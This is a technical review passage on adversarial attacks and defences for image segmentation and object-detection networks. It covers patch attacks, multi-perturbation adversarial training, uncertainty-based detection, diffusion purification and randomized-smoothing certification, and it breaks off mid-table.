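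Patches can change the labels of distant pixels because segmentation networks use context. A stretch of road is easier to recognise if the network also uses the kerb and the cars around it, so modern designs pass information across the whole image. Nakka and Salzmann compared a simple fully convolutional network with three designs that use context, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet, all with the same kind of backbone. Perturbing small static regions barely changed the fully convolutional network's labels for distant cars and pedestrians, but it strongly affected those of the other three.

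Attention is the most direct route. In an attention layer, each location compares itself with every other location and gets a score for each. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the location's new features are the weighted average of the features everywhere. Suppose there are 1,000 locations, and a patch raises the score of its own location to 10 above all the others. Its weight is then

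e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 999) ≈ 0.96

and if it achieves this for every location, the whole image takes on mostly the patch's features.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a patch attack on normally trained ADE20K networks in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*. They placed a 150 × 150 patch in the lower right corner and optimised it for 400 steps to make the network replace every class in the scene with one that was absent. The table gives the mIoU between the network's output and the attacker's false map, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

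| Decoder and backbone | Attention | Match with false map (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt | None | 5.9 |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | None | 7.0 |
| FPN, PoolFormer | None | 9.6 |
| SeMask, Swin | Local | 29.3 |
| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | Global | 40.4 |
| Segmenter, ViT | Global | 74.6 |
| UPerNet, DeiT | Global | 79.2 |

PoolFormer is a transformer-like design that replaces attention with simple averaging, while Nonlocal adds attention to a convolutional network. Their scores suggest that attention matters more than whether the backbone is a transformer. Yuan and colleagues then capped the attention weight of any single location at 0.3 and randomly dropped some weights. This cut the attacker's match on SegFormer, another transformer, from 49.3% to 33.7% and left clean mIoU unchanged at about 48%. The cap helps only partly, because a patch usually covers several locations. With 1,000 locations,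 four at the maximum score could still take 63% of the weight between them.

These results also make it harder to choose a robust network. On ADE20K, the adversarially trained Segmenter clearly beat the adversarially trained UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone at 8/255 and 12/255. But in the patch test, which used normally trained networks of these two designs, the UPerNet did far better than the Segmenter. Nobody seems to have run the patch test on the adversarially trained versions, so a defender choosing between them would have to do it.

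### Patches that transfer

The attacks above use the weights of the network they target. Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, designed one patch to work on many images and on networks the attacker cannot inspect. They optimise it first on SegFormer alone, then jointly on SegFormer and PIDNet-S, a convolutional network. The gradients of the two networks often conflict, so the loss favours patches for which they agree. Random scaling, rotation and shifting at every step imitate changes of viewpoint.

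The patch is 200 × 200 pixels, or 1.9% of a Cityscapes image. It sits on or near poles, the class SegFormer predicted with the least certainty. Only the first two of the six networks in the table were used to create the patch.

| Network | Clean mIoU | Random patch | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 87.0 | 86.5 | 73.0 |
| SegFormer | 74.3 | 74.3 | 67.8 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.8 | 86.2 | 73.9 |
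| PIDNet-L | 90.4 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 64.1 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 60.4 |

A random patch lowers mIoU by less than one point, so covering part of the scene accounts for little of the damage. An earlier patch optimised on PIDNet-S alone had almost no effect on the other networks. OmniPatch lowers their mIoU by 7 to 15 points. This is much less than white-box attacks achieve, but OmniPatch needs no access to the target network. Aggarwal and colleagues did not print the patch. They also do not describe any of the six networks as adversarially trained, so their result establishes a threat but does not show how well adversarial training counters it.

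### Patches against adversarially trained networks

Yuan and colleagues ran the most direct test. They attacked Cityscapes networks trained with DDC-AT, using a 100 × 100 patch in the lower right corner to cause as many errors as possible. The table gives mIoU against the correct labels.

| Network | Clean, normal training | Patch, normal training | Clean, DDC-AT | Patch, DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
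| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 25.5 | 75.2 | 34.8 |
| SegFormer | 78.6 | 23.6 | 76.9 | 32.9 |
| SeMask, Swin | 79.1 | 37.8 | 77.1 | 49.7 |
| UPerNet, Swin | 78.9 | 35.6 | 76.3 | 48.2 |

DDC-AT raised mIoU under the patch by 9 to 13 points on all four networks, but the patch still lowered each network's mIoU by at least 27 points. If Yuan and colleagues kept the method's original training attack, which makes small changes to the whole image, some protection carries over to patches.

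Even this modest gain may be overstated, because the patch attack was DAG, which gave the most inflated estimate of DDC-AT's robustness in the ten-attack evaluation by Halmosi and colleagues. The patch version uses different settings, so it may not share that weakness, but a patch test with several attacks might find much less protection.

In a second comparison, Yuan and colleagues tested ten patch attacks on a SegFormer trained with ten-step PGD. Under several of these attacks, adversarial training reduced the match between the network's output and the attacker's false map by about a quarter to a third. They do not say whether the training perturbations covered the whole image or only a patch, and the PGD attack they define for their tests is confined to a patch. The comparison therefore shows that adversarial training can help against patches, but it does not show that training on small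 image-wide changes helps.

### SegGuard

In *SegGuard*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse train directly on patches, and their defence depends on doing so. Optimising a patch pixel by pixel can take over an hour, which is far too long to repeat whenever the network's weights change. They instead train a second network, a generator, that turns random noise into a patch in a single pass.

1. The generator trains for 20 epochs against the unprotected segmentation network.
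2. For another 50 epochs, the two networks take turns. The generator learns to make more damaging patches, and the segmentation network learns to label both clean and patched images correctly.
3. The training program places each patch at a random position and varies its size by up to 20%.

Some of the generators are designed only to lower mIoU. Conditional generators take a class as input and make a patch meant to get that class predicted across the scene. The "unseen" test attack is a 300 × 600 patch, about 9% of the image, that an optimiser adjusts pixel by pixel. The algorithm is new but the attack is still a patch, so it only tests generalisation to other patches.

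The table gives results for DDRNet, a fast network for street scenes. The untargeted columns show mIoU. The insertion columns show the IoU of the class that the patch is meant to spread, averaged over 19 such classes. All scores exclude the pixels under the patch.

| Generator used in training | No patch | Untargeted, generated | Untargeted, pixel-optimised | Insertion, generated | Insertion, pixel-optimised |
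|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 36 | 53 | 31 | 16 |
| Small, unconditional | 77 | 72 | 63 | 62 | 23 |
| Large, unconditional | 76 | 73 | 71 | 74 | 44 |
| Small, conditional | 77 | 75 | 61 | 76 | 27 |
| Large, conditional | 76 | 75 | 74 | 75 | 74 |

With the large conditional generator, patches have almost no effect outside the area they cover, and clean mIoU falls by only two points. The same generator gives the best protection against pixel-optimised insertion patches on two other networks, BiSeNet and ICNet.

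The small conditional generator, however, leaves DDRNet at 27% against pixel-optimised insertion patches, not much better than no defence, though it protects the network almost perfectly against generated ones. The small generators produce square, low-resolution patches, while the large ones produce detailed rectangles closer in shape to the test patch. Including patches in training was therefore not enough; they also had to closely resemble the test patches.

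Gittings and colleagues tested white-box attacks, in which the attacker had the defended networks' weights. But they optimised each patch to work across many images and at random positions, whereas Yuan and colleagues optimised theirs for one image and one position. An attacker who knows exactly where a car's camera will see a sign could optimise a patch more like Yuan and colleagues'. Patch size is another open question, since enlarging Yuan and colleagues' patch from 100 × 100 to 175 × 175 raised the attacker's match on an undefended SegFormer from 31.7% to 55.6%.

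## Training against several attacks or a broader attack set

A defender who does not know the attack in advance can train on several attacks at once, train on one much broader perturbation set, or update the network whenever a new attack appears. Segmentation researchers have hardly tried any of these approaches. Park and colleagues describe training each model on one attack as standard practice, and Song and colleagues' 2026 EroSeg method is also built around a single attack. The closest recent experiments train object detectors, which draw a box around each object instead of labelling every pixel. Most of the other evidence comes from image classifiers.

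### Varied patches for object detectors

Optimising a patch against a detector is slow, which limits how many patches a defender can train on. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) speeds this up by optimising on small random samples of images.

1. The program draws about 550 images from the 23,453 available.
2. It optimises a patch on them for 200 epochs to make the detector miss objects, and saves the result.
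3. It draws a new sample and continues from the same patch, which gradually changes into a different one.

This produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, or 4.5 hours each, compared with 49.4 hours for a patch optimised on all the images. The faster patches were slightly weaker. Lee and colleagues then trained the detector YOLOv5 on 50 of them, with equal numbers of clean and patched images. The table gives the share of objects that the detector missed.

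| Detector | Noise patch | Patches optimised on the original detector | Patches optimised on the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5 | 62.1 | – |
| Retrained | 17.8 | 16.2 | 58.8 |

Training almost eliminated the effect of the patches it used, but an attacker who reran the same method against the retrained detector could still hide 58.8% of objects, down from 62.1%. Lee and colleagues call this an improvement in inherent robustness, which overstates so small a drop. An optimised patch hid only about 10 percentage points more objects than random noise did on the original detector, but 41 points more on the retrained one. The detector had apparently learned to cope with covered objects and familiar patterns, but not with newly optimised patches.

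Even the 16.2% may be too optimistic. The retrained detector's average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, was 46.8% on clean images but 75.5% on images with the known patches. A patch should not make objects easier to find, so the detector may have learned that a patch marks an object, or the test may have reused training images.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, warn of the first problem and put patches on only a quarter of the people in their training images. In each of five rounds, they optimised new patches against the current YOLOv10 detector, then trained a new detector on them. When they used only the latest three patches, each new detector resisted the previous round's patches less well than its predecessor had. Keeping all the earlier patches in training solved this. Average precision on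 clean images stayed at 0.58 to 0.59, but every round required 150 epochs of patch optimisation and 100 epochs of detector training. Bayer and colleagues still concluded that adversarial training alone was not enough to harden the detector efficiently.

Their test patches were new, but all of them targeted people. *AdROD* (2026) found that attacks with a patch on a car succeeded more than half the time against a detector trained on patched stop signs. A defender who trains on many patches therefore still assumes something about which objects the attacker will choose.

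Some evidence also comes from depth estimation, which, like segmentation, makes a prediction for every pixel. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) tested a hardened network against patches, small changes to all pixels and unlimited changes to a few pixels. In its example street scenes, none of these attacks caused much error in the estimated distances.

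### Average and worst-case training

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two objectives for defending against n perturbation sets, Δ₁ to Δₙ. Here, Lᵢ is the highest loss that any perturbation in Δᵢ causes on an image.

Average: minimise over θ: E [ (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ ]

Worst case: minimise over θ: E [ maxᵢ Lᵢ ]

Average training and worst-case training both run all n attacks on every image. Average training then uses all n attacked copies, while worst-case training keeps only the copy with the highest loss. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) explains that average training suits an attacker who picks an attack at random, and worst-case training suits one who picks the strongest.

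Suppose small changes to the whole image raise the loss to 1.0, a patch raises it to 2.0, and training can make one of two updates to the weights.

| | Small changes | Patch | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 2.0 |
| Update A | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.15 | 2.1 |
| Update B | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.45 | 1.6 |

Training on the average loss selects update A, although it makes the patch slightly more damaging, whereas training on the worst-case loss selects update B, which reduces protection against small changes somewhat.

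Worst-case training could go wrong in segmentation because the loss is an average over pixels. If a patch erases a pedestrian who fills 1% of the image, and the loss on those pixels rises by 5, the image's loss rises by only 0.05. Training would instead select any image-wide attack that raises the loss by more than that, and the network would never train on the patch. A defender would have to give the pedestrian's pixels more weight or use each attack on a share of the training images.

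In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) combined the attacks more closely. At every step, their multi steepest descent (MSD) tries one move for each norm, clips each result to that norm's limit, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes).

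| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Worst attack on each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| Worst case | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Compared with training on ℓ∞ alone, MSD lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by less than 3 points and triples accuracy against the worst of the attacks. Average training did better than worst-case training on this second measure, even though worst-case training is meant to optimise it. Maini and colleagues found both methods hard to tune, and on handwritten digits only a tenth of their worst-case runs exceeded 40% accuracy against the combined attacks. In Tramèr and Boneh's own CIFAR-10 experiment, worst-case training was slightly ahead, at 61.1% against 59.4%. How well training optimises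 its objective seems to matter at least as much as the choice of objective.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained a separate network for each attack. These networks reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and 66.2% against ℓ1 changes, so one could hope for at most 66.2% from a single network facing both. Worst-case training fell about 5 points short of that.

Some loss may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that it is for an artificial task with one strong feature, usually equal to +1 or −1 according to the class, and many weak, noisy ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, with averages of +0.02 or −0.02. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 reverses all the weak averages but barely affects the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but would need a budget of 400 to reverse the weak ones. A classifier can resist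 the ℓ∞ attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the ℓ1 attacker by relying on the weak ones. For this task, no classifier has an average error below one half across the two attacks, which is no better than always guessing the same class. Photographs may not have this structure, so the proof shows only that such a conflict can arise.

Training on a list of attacks also assumes that the attacker will use them one at a time. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on the worse of two attacks, ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker chose one of the two for each image, but fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker versions of both.

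The computation grows with the length of the list. Four attacks of seven steps each need 28 attack steps per image instead of seven. Stochastic adversarial training, from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020), chooses one attack at random each time, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of attacks. Results for random choice vary widely. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) got 0.7% accuracy against the worst of four attacks on CIFAR-10 with random choice, compared with 21.4% for worst-case training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* reports 30.8% for random choice and 37.4% for worst-case training on a similar list with a smaller ℓ2 limit, and random choice took about a fifth of the time.

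### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed replacing the list with a single set that contains every change a person would not notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference. To compare two images, LPIPS runs both through a trained network and collects the features at several layers. It scales the list of features at each location to length 1 and divides by the square root of the number of locations in the layer. If φ(x) is the resulting long list of numbers, the distance and the perturbation set are

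d(x, x′) = ‖ φ(x) − φ(x′) ‖₂

Δ = { δ : d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε }

Clipping an image back into this set is difficult because a neural network defines the set's boundary. The training attack instead raises L − λ · max(0, d − ε), which subtracts a penalty when d exceeds the limit ε. Some training images still end up slightly outside the set.

To check LPIPS distance against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference.

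The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the earlier result for ℓ∞ training as a baseline. Perceptual training can compute LPIPS with either the network being trained or a separate one, in this case AlexNet, an early image classifier.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, limit 1 | Shifted pixels | Recolouring | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
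| Worst case of the four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual, own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Perceptual training matched or beat worst-case training without using any of the four attacks, and took a quarter of the time. Its ℓ∞ accuracy was about 20 points lower than that of training on ℓ∞ alone, and the AlexNet version also lost 15 points on clean images.

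Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the perceptual set already contains much of what the four attacks can do, so the attacks were not entirely "unseen". The method works by training on a broader set, but the network is still weak within that set. A stronger perceptual attack reduced the AlexNet version's accuracy to 9.8%.

Perceptual training also assumes that the attacker wants to stay unnoticed. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude patches from their attack set because people can see them, so a sticker on a wall remains as much of a problem as before.

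Moving the method to segmentation would raise another difficulty. The LPIPS distance averages over locations, so a complete change to a small area adds little to it. Two feature vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so if the features change completely at 1% of locations in each of five layers, the distance is at most √(5 × 0.01 × 4), or 0.45. That is within the limit of 0.5 that Laidlaw and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 test attacks. An attacker could perhaps paint road over a distant pedestrian and stay within that limit, and training would then teach the network to label plain road as a person. The calculation ignores that deeper features depend on wide patches of the image, which would increase the distance, but a defender would probably still need a separate limit for each region.

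### Updating a deployed network

A defender can also wait for new attacks and retrain the network on each as it appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* tested this on CIFAR-10, starting from a network trained on ℓ2 changes. The next table gives accuracy when each update used only the newest attack. The regularised version adds a penalty to the loss,

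λ · max ‖ h(x′) − h(x) ‖₂

where h(x) stands for the logits and x′ is any image the current attack can produce. The penalty discourages the network from letting an attack move its logits far, even if the predicted class stays the same.

| Newest attack | ℓ2, plain | Shifted pixels, plain | ℓ2, regularised | Shifted pixels, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 69.8 | 48.2 |
| Shifted pixels | 45.5 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
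| ℓ∞ | 70.5 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 47.3 |
| Recolouring | 66.5 | 3.9 | 61.6 | 25.8 |

Without the penalty, the network learned to resist shifted pixels but lost almost all of that resistance within two updates. The penalty slowed the decline but did not stop it. It also gave the network considerable protection against shifted pixels before it had trained on any, though this depended on the settings. In a separate experiment with half the penalty, the score against shifted pixels before this training was 17.4% instead of 48.2%. The tests with shifted pixels used only 20 attack steps, so a stronger attack might lower these scores.

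Mixing older attacks into each update works better. One strategy draws an attack at random for each batch, favouring those that currently cause the most loss. After training on all four attacks with this strategy and the penalty, the network had 58.5% accuracy against shifted pixels and 34.9% against the worst of the four. Its accuracy against ℓ∞ changes was 36.4%, about 15 points below that of a network trained only on ℓ∞ changes.

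The whole sequence took 26.9 hours, compared with 61.1 hours for worst-case training from scratch, which reached 37.4% against the worst of the four. Fine-tuning on the worst of all known attacks, without the penalty, is simpler and did about equally well, reaching 36.0% in 26.8 hours. Its updates slowed from 4.0 hours to 8.5 as the list of attacks grew, while the regularised updates stayed at about 3 hours, so the penalty should save more time over a longer sequence. On two other datasets, training from scratch on all the attacks worked better than updating. Fine-tuning can also save time when the defender knows all the attacks from the start. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier method that uses it to cover several norms.

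Continual updating assumes that the defender will learn of each new attack and can reproduce it. The network remains exposed to that attack until the update is complete. A carmaker might hear of a published attack within days, but an attacker with a private method has no reason to reveal it.

### What theory says about unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues (2022) asked when robustness to a known set S extends to a larger, unknown set T that contains S. They split the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier, and defined the variation of h over a set as the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

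V(h, T) = E [ max ‖ h(x₁) − h(x₂) ‖₂ ], with x₁ and x₂ both in T(x)

Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over the two sets. The main bound is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ limits how much the classifier's output can change for a given change in the features, and ρ limits how much the loss can change for a given change in the output. Both sets contain the clean image, and no attack in T can move the features further from their clean values than V(h, T) allows on average. The loss can therefore rise only by a limited amount above the clean loss, and the clean loss is never more than the worst loss over S.

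The defender cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume there is an expansion function s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the network could learn. If s exists, reducing the variation over the known set also lowers the bound on the variation over the unknown set. In ordinary training, where S contains only the clean image, such a function generally does not exist, because the variation over S is zero for every network, however much an attack could move the features.

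For linear feature extractors and norm limits, Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists, provided the extractor does not respond far more strongly in some directions than in others. Even a valid function may be of little practical use. In the earlier linear example, if S contains the 8/255 changes and T adds the dark patch, the variation over T is at most 13.3 times the variation over S, whatever the weights. Concentrating the weights on 500 inputs lowers the resulting bound on the variation over T from 83 to 42, but the actual variation rises from 7.1 to 41.6.

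Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and that it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks. They measured 315 saved versions of a small CIFAR-10 classifier and found that a straight line with a fairly low slope covered all of them. They tested only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, so the results provide little evidence about patches.

They also turned the theory into a training method by adding the variation over S to the loss. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained at 8/255, accuracy against the worst of several larger sets rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, and accuracy at 8/255 rose from 47.5% to 48.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%, and training took more computation because the method searches for the two most different versions of each image.

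## Detecting, cleaning or certifying inputs instead of training on an attack

A defender who can't list the likely attacks may prefer to deal with an attack when the image arrives rather than train on any. A detector raises an alarm if the network's output looks abnormal. Purification cleans the image before segmentation. Certification proves that no attack of a stated size can change the labels of certain pixels. All three methods still assume something about the attacker, but not necessarily a particular attack algorithm.

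### Detecting attacks from the network's uncertainty

The detector that Maag and colleagues developed uses only the class probabilities the network already computes. For a pixel with probabilities p₁ to p_K, it calculates the entropy

E = −(1 / log K) · Σ p_k log p_k

which is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when all classes are equally likely. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a pixel with probabilities of 0.98 for road and 0.02 for pavement has an entropy of 0.03, and an even split between the two gives 0.24. Successfully attacked regions often have a higher entropy than the same regions in the clean image.

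The detector also takes one minus the largest probability at each pixel, and the gap between the two largest. It averages these three measures over the image and adds the average probability of each class, which makes 22 numbers per image on Cityscapes. Maag and colleagues compared several ways of using them:

- The simplest detector applies a threshold to the average entropy.
- A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the numbers from clean images and flags anything outside it. A similar method fits an ellipsoid. Neither needs any attacked images.
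- A logistic regression learns to separate clean images from those altered by one weak attack, a targeted FGSM with a limit of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The test then uses other attacks.

They also trained a small network on the whole entropy map, using the same FGSM images.

Across five segmentation networks and a wide range of attacks, the average detection accuracy was 89.36%. This figure is somewhat optimistic because each score uses whichever of 40 alarm thresholds worked best in that test, whereas a deployed detector would have to use the same threshold for all attacks.

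Results also varied widely around the average. The detectors did well against attacks that delete cars or pedestrians, with an area under the ROC curve between 80% and 100% on DeepLabv3+, where 50% is chance. In the earlier paper by Maag and Fischer, the logistic regression reached 96.89% accuracy against a universal pattern that hides pedestrians. But that pattern could change each colour value by up to 25.5 out of 255, about three times the usual limit, so a fainter one might be harder to detect.

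Untargeted iterative FGSM was among the hardest attacks to detect, despite doing a lot of damage. It made the network label large regions with a few wrong classes, often with low uncertainty. In Maag and Fischer's example images, the average entropy fell below that of the clean image, so a detector that flags high entropy would miss the attack. Detection was also weaker for small FGSM perturbations and for the two transformer networks, SETR and SegFormer. A patch caused 36 percentage points more errors on one network than on another, and Maag and Fischer detected it better on the network where it caused more errors.

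The formula helps explain the confident errors. Entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which class each one belongs to. If an attack swaps the probabilities of road and person at a pixel, the entropy and the other two uncertainty measures stay the same. Only the average class probabilities change, and swapping across a pedestrian who fills 1% of the image changes each average by at most 0.01.

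Training the detector on one attack partly brings back the need to assume something about the attack. On the transformers, the logistic regression clearly beat the methods fitted only to clean images, but those methods beat it on the convolutional DDRNet. Maag and colleagues concluded that the DDRNet detector had not learned enough about the other attacks from the one it was trained on. A defender would have to choose between the methods without knowing the real attack.

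A more serious assumption in both papers is that the attacker, who may know everything about the segmentation network, cannot access the detector. Neither paper tests an attack designed to evade the detector, though such an attack looks feasible. The 22 numbers are simple functions of the network's output, so an attacker could add a term to the loss that keeps them close to their clean values. An attacker without access to the detector could train a substitute on public street scenes. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the detector would have to be tested against both kinds of attacker.

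Even a perfect detector does not restore the correct labels. A car would need a second sensor or a safe way to stop, and it would have to cope with false alarms. Both papers report one score at a false alarm rate of 5% on clean images. For a camera that takes 20 images a second, that is an average of one false alarm per second.

Earlier work on detection used spatial consistency. In 2018, Xiao and others cut overlapping patches from an image at random, segmented each separately, and checked whether the results agreed where the patches overlapped. Maag and Fischer, who knew of no other detector for segmentation attacks, point out that this method needs many runs of the network, whereas the entropy detector needs only one. Xiao and others also tested their method only on attacks that impose a chosen segmentation map.

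### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses one to clean an attacked image x before classification. It first adds noise,

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

and then runs the model's denoising steps to get a clean-looking image. With a standard noise schedule and a tenth of the full noising process, α is about 0.90. If colours run from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an 8/255 perturbation changes each colour by at most 0.06. The noise swamps the perturbation but leaves most large shapes recognisable.

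Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as DiffPure adds more noise. But too much noise destroys the image content, so the defender has to choose an intermediate amount. The claim that DiffPure does not depend on the threat model is based on training both the diffusion model and the classifier without attacked images.

The best amount of noise does depend on the attack, though. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the best setting was 0.075 of the noising process for ℓ∞ changes, 0.1 for ℓ2 changes and 0.15 for shifted pixels. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, add that a defender generally cannot validate such settings properly without attacked images. A defender who tunes the noise against ℓ∞ attacks is assuming something about the attack, even if no network is trained on it.

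In its original evaluation, DiffPure had 70.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design trained without extra data. Its accuracy was 55.0% to 70.9% against three kinds of attack, including one that shifts pixels.

These scores depended on attacks for which useful gradients were hard to compute. Differentiating through the whole defence means going back through many denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes the gradient every time. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. Lee and Kim found that errors in the numerical solution weakened the attack. They instead computed gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps, averaged them over 20 random draws, and took 200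 PGD steps. The table shows how much the estimate for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. BPDA replaces the purifier with a simple approximation when computing gradients.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.5 |
| PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.4 |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6 |
| AutoAttack, shortened purifier | 63.6 |
| PGD, shortened purifier | 46.8 |
| Attack with the random draws fixed | 16.8 |

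DiffPure's accuracy of 46.8% is about 18 points below that of the adversarially trained classifier it had seemed to beat by 5. Another purification method, GDMP, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%, and DISCO, which cleans images without diffusion, fell from 47.2% to zero. DiffPure's accuracy fell much less for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, to 79.5%. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) later designed a loss for the intermediate denoising steps, and they report that their attack lowered accuracy more than 20 points further than earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 points further on ImageNet.

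The last row of the table comes from another group's test, which Liu and Wei (2025) discuss in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. Fixing the random draws lets the attacker optimise against the exact noise the purifier will add, which is too pessimistic if the defender draws fresh, unpredictable noise for every image. But Liu and Wei found that averaging over draws does not fully solve the attacker's gradient problem, so the 46.8% may still be too high for a defender who draws fresh noise.

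Liu and Wei also tested whether purification moves an attacked image back towards the clean one, and found that it moves the image further away. On CIFAR-10, purification raised the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image from 1.1 to 3.6 and lowered structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, from 0.97 to 0.80. They attribute the real gain in robustness to compression, meaning that for a fixed random draw, purification brings slightly different inputs much closer together.

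This distance from the clean image could matter more for segmentation than for classification. A slightly redrawn dog can still be correctly labelled "dog", but a redrawn street might have its kerb in a different place or lack a distant pedestrian. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that the process can produce a high-quality image whose content differs completely from the original. Researchers have applied older cleaning methods to segmentation, including a denoising autoencoder and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small pieces of others. Published tests of diffusion purification on segmentation are hard to find, so its value there is essentially unknown.

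Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use, but Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, report a purifier that takes about 0.2 seconds. Evaluation is still a problem. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *NADD*, amplify the noise and report a record 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack. In Lee and Kim's comparison, AutoAttack was a weaker attack on DiffPure than PGD, leaving it with 17 points more accuracy.

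### Certifying pixels with random noise

SegCertify, the method in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021), also adds noise, but uses it to prove something about each pixel.

1. It segments 10 copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and picks the most common class at each pixel.
2. It segments n more noisy copies, usually 100, and counts how often each pixel gets that class.
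3. It tests whether the true probability of the class under noise is above a threshold τ, such as 0.75.
4. If the evidence is strong enough, the pixel keeps the label. Otherwise it stays unlabelled.

The labels that remain cannot change under any perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is at most

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674, or 0.17. The reasoning is that a small shift of the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. A class with a 75% share of that cloud keeps at least half of it after any shift of up to R, and so is still the most common class.

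Leaving pixels unlabelled is essential, because otherwise one unstable pixel on a boundary could spoil the certificate for the whole image. The statistical test also has to allow for the number of pixels. A full Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million, so separate tests with an error rate of 0.1% could give some 2,000 false certificates. SegCertify uses the Holm correction, which keeps the chance of any false certificate in the image below 0.1%. At its strictest stage, this requires at least 98 of 100 noisy copies to agree on a pixel. A higher τ gives a larger radius but needs more copies. With τ = 0.95, 100 copies would not be enough even if they all agreed.

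The table gives results for 100 Cityscapes images. Some versions shrink the noisy image before segmenting it, which removes part of the noise. Accuracy for the smoothed networks counts only correct labels that have a certificate.

| Network | Radius | Accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) | Unlabelled (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, full size | – | 97 | 81 | 0 | 0.5 |
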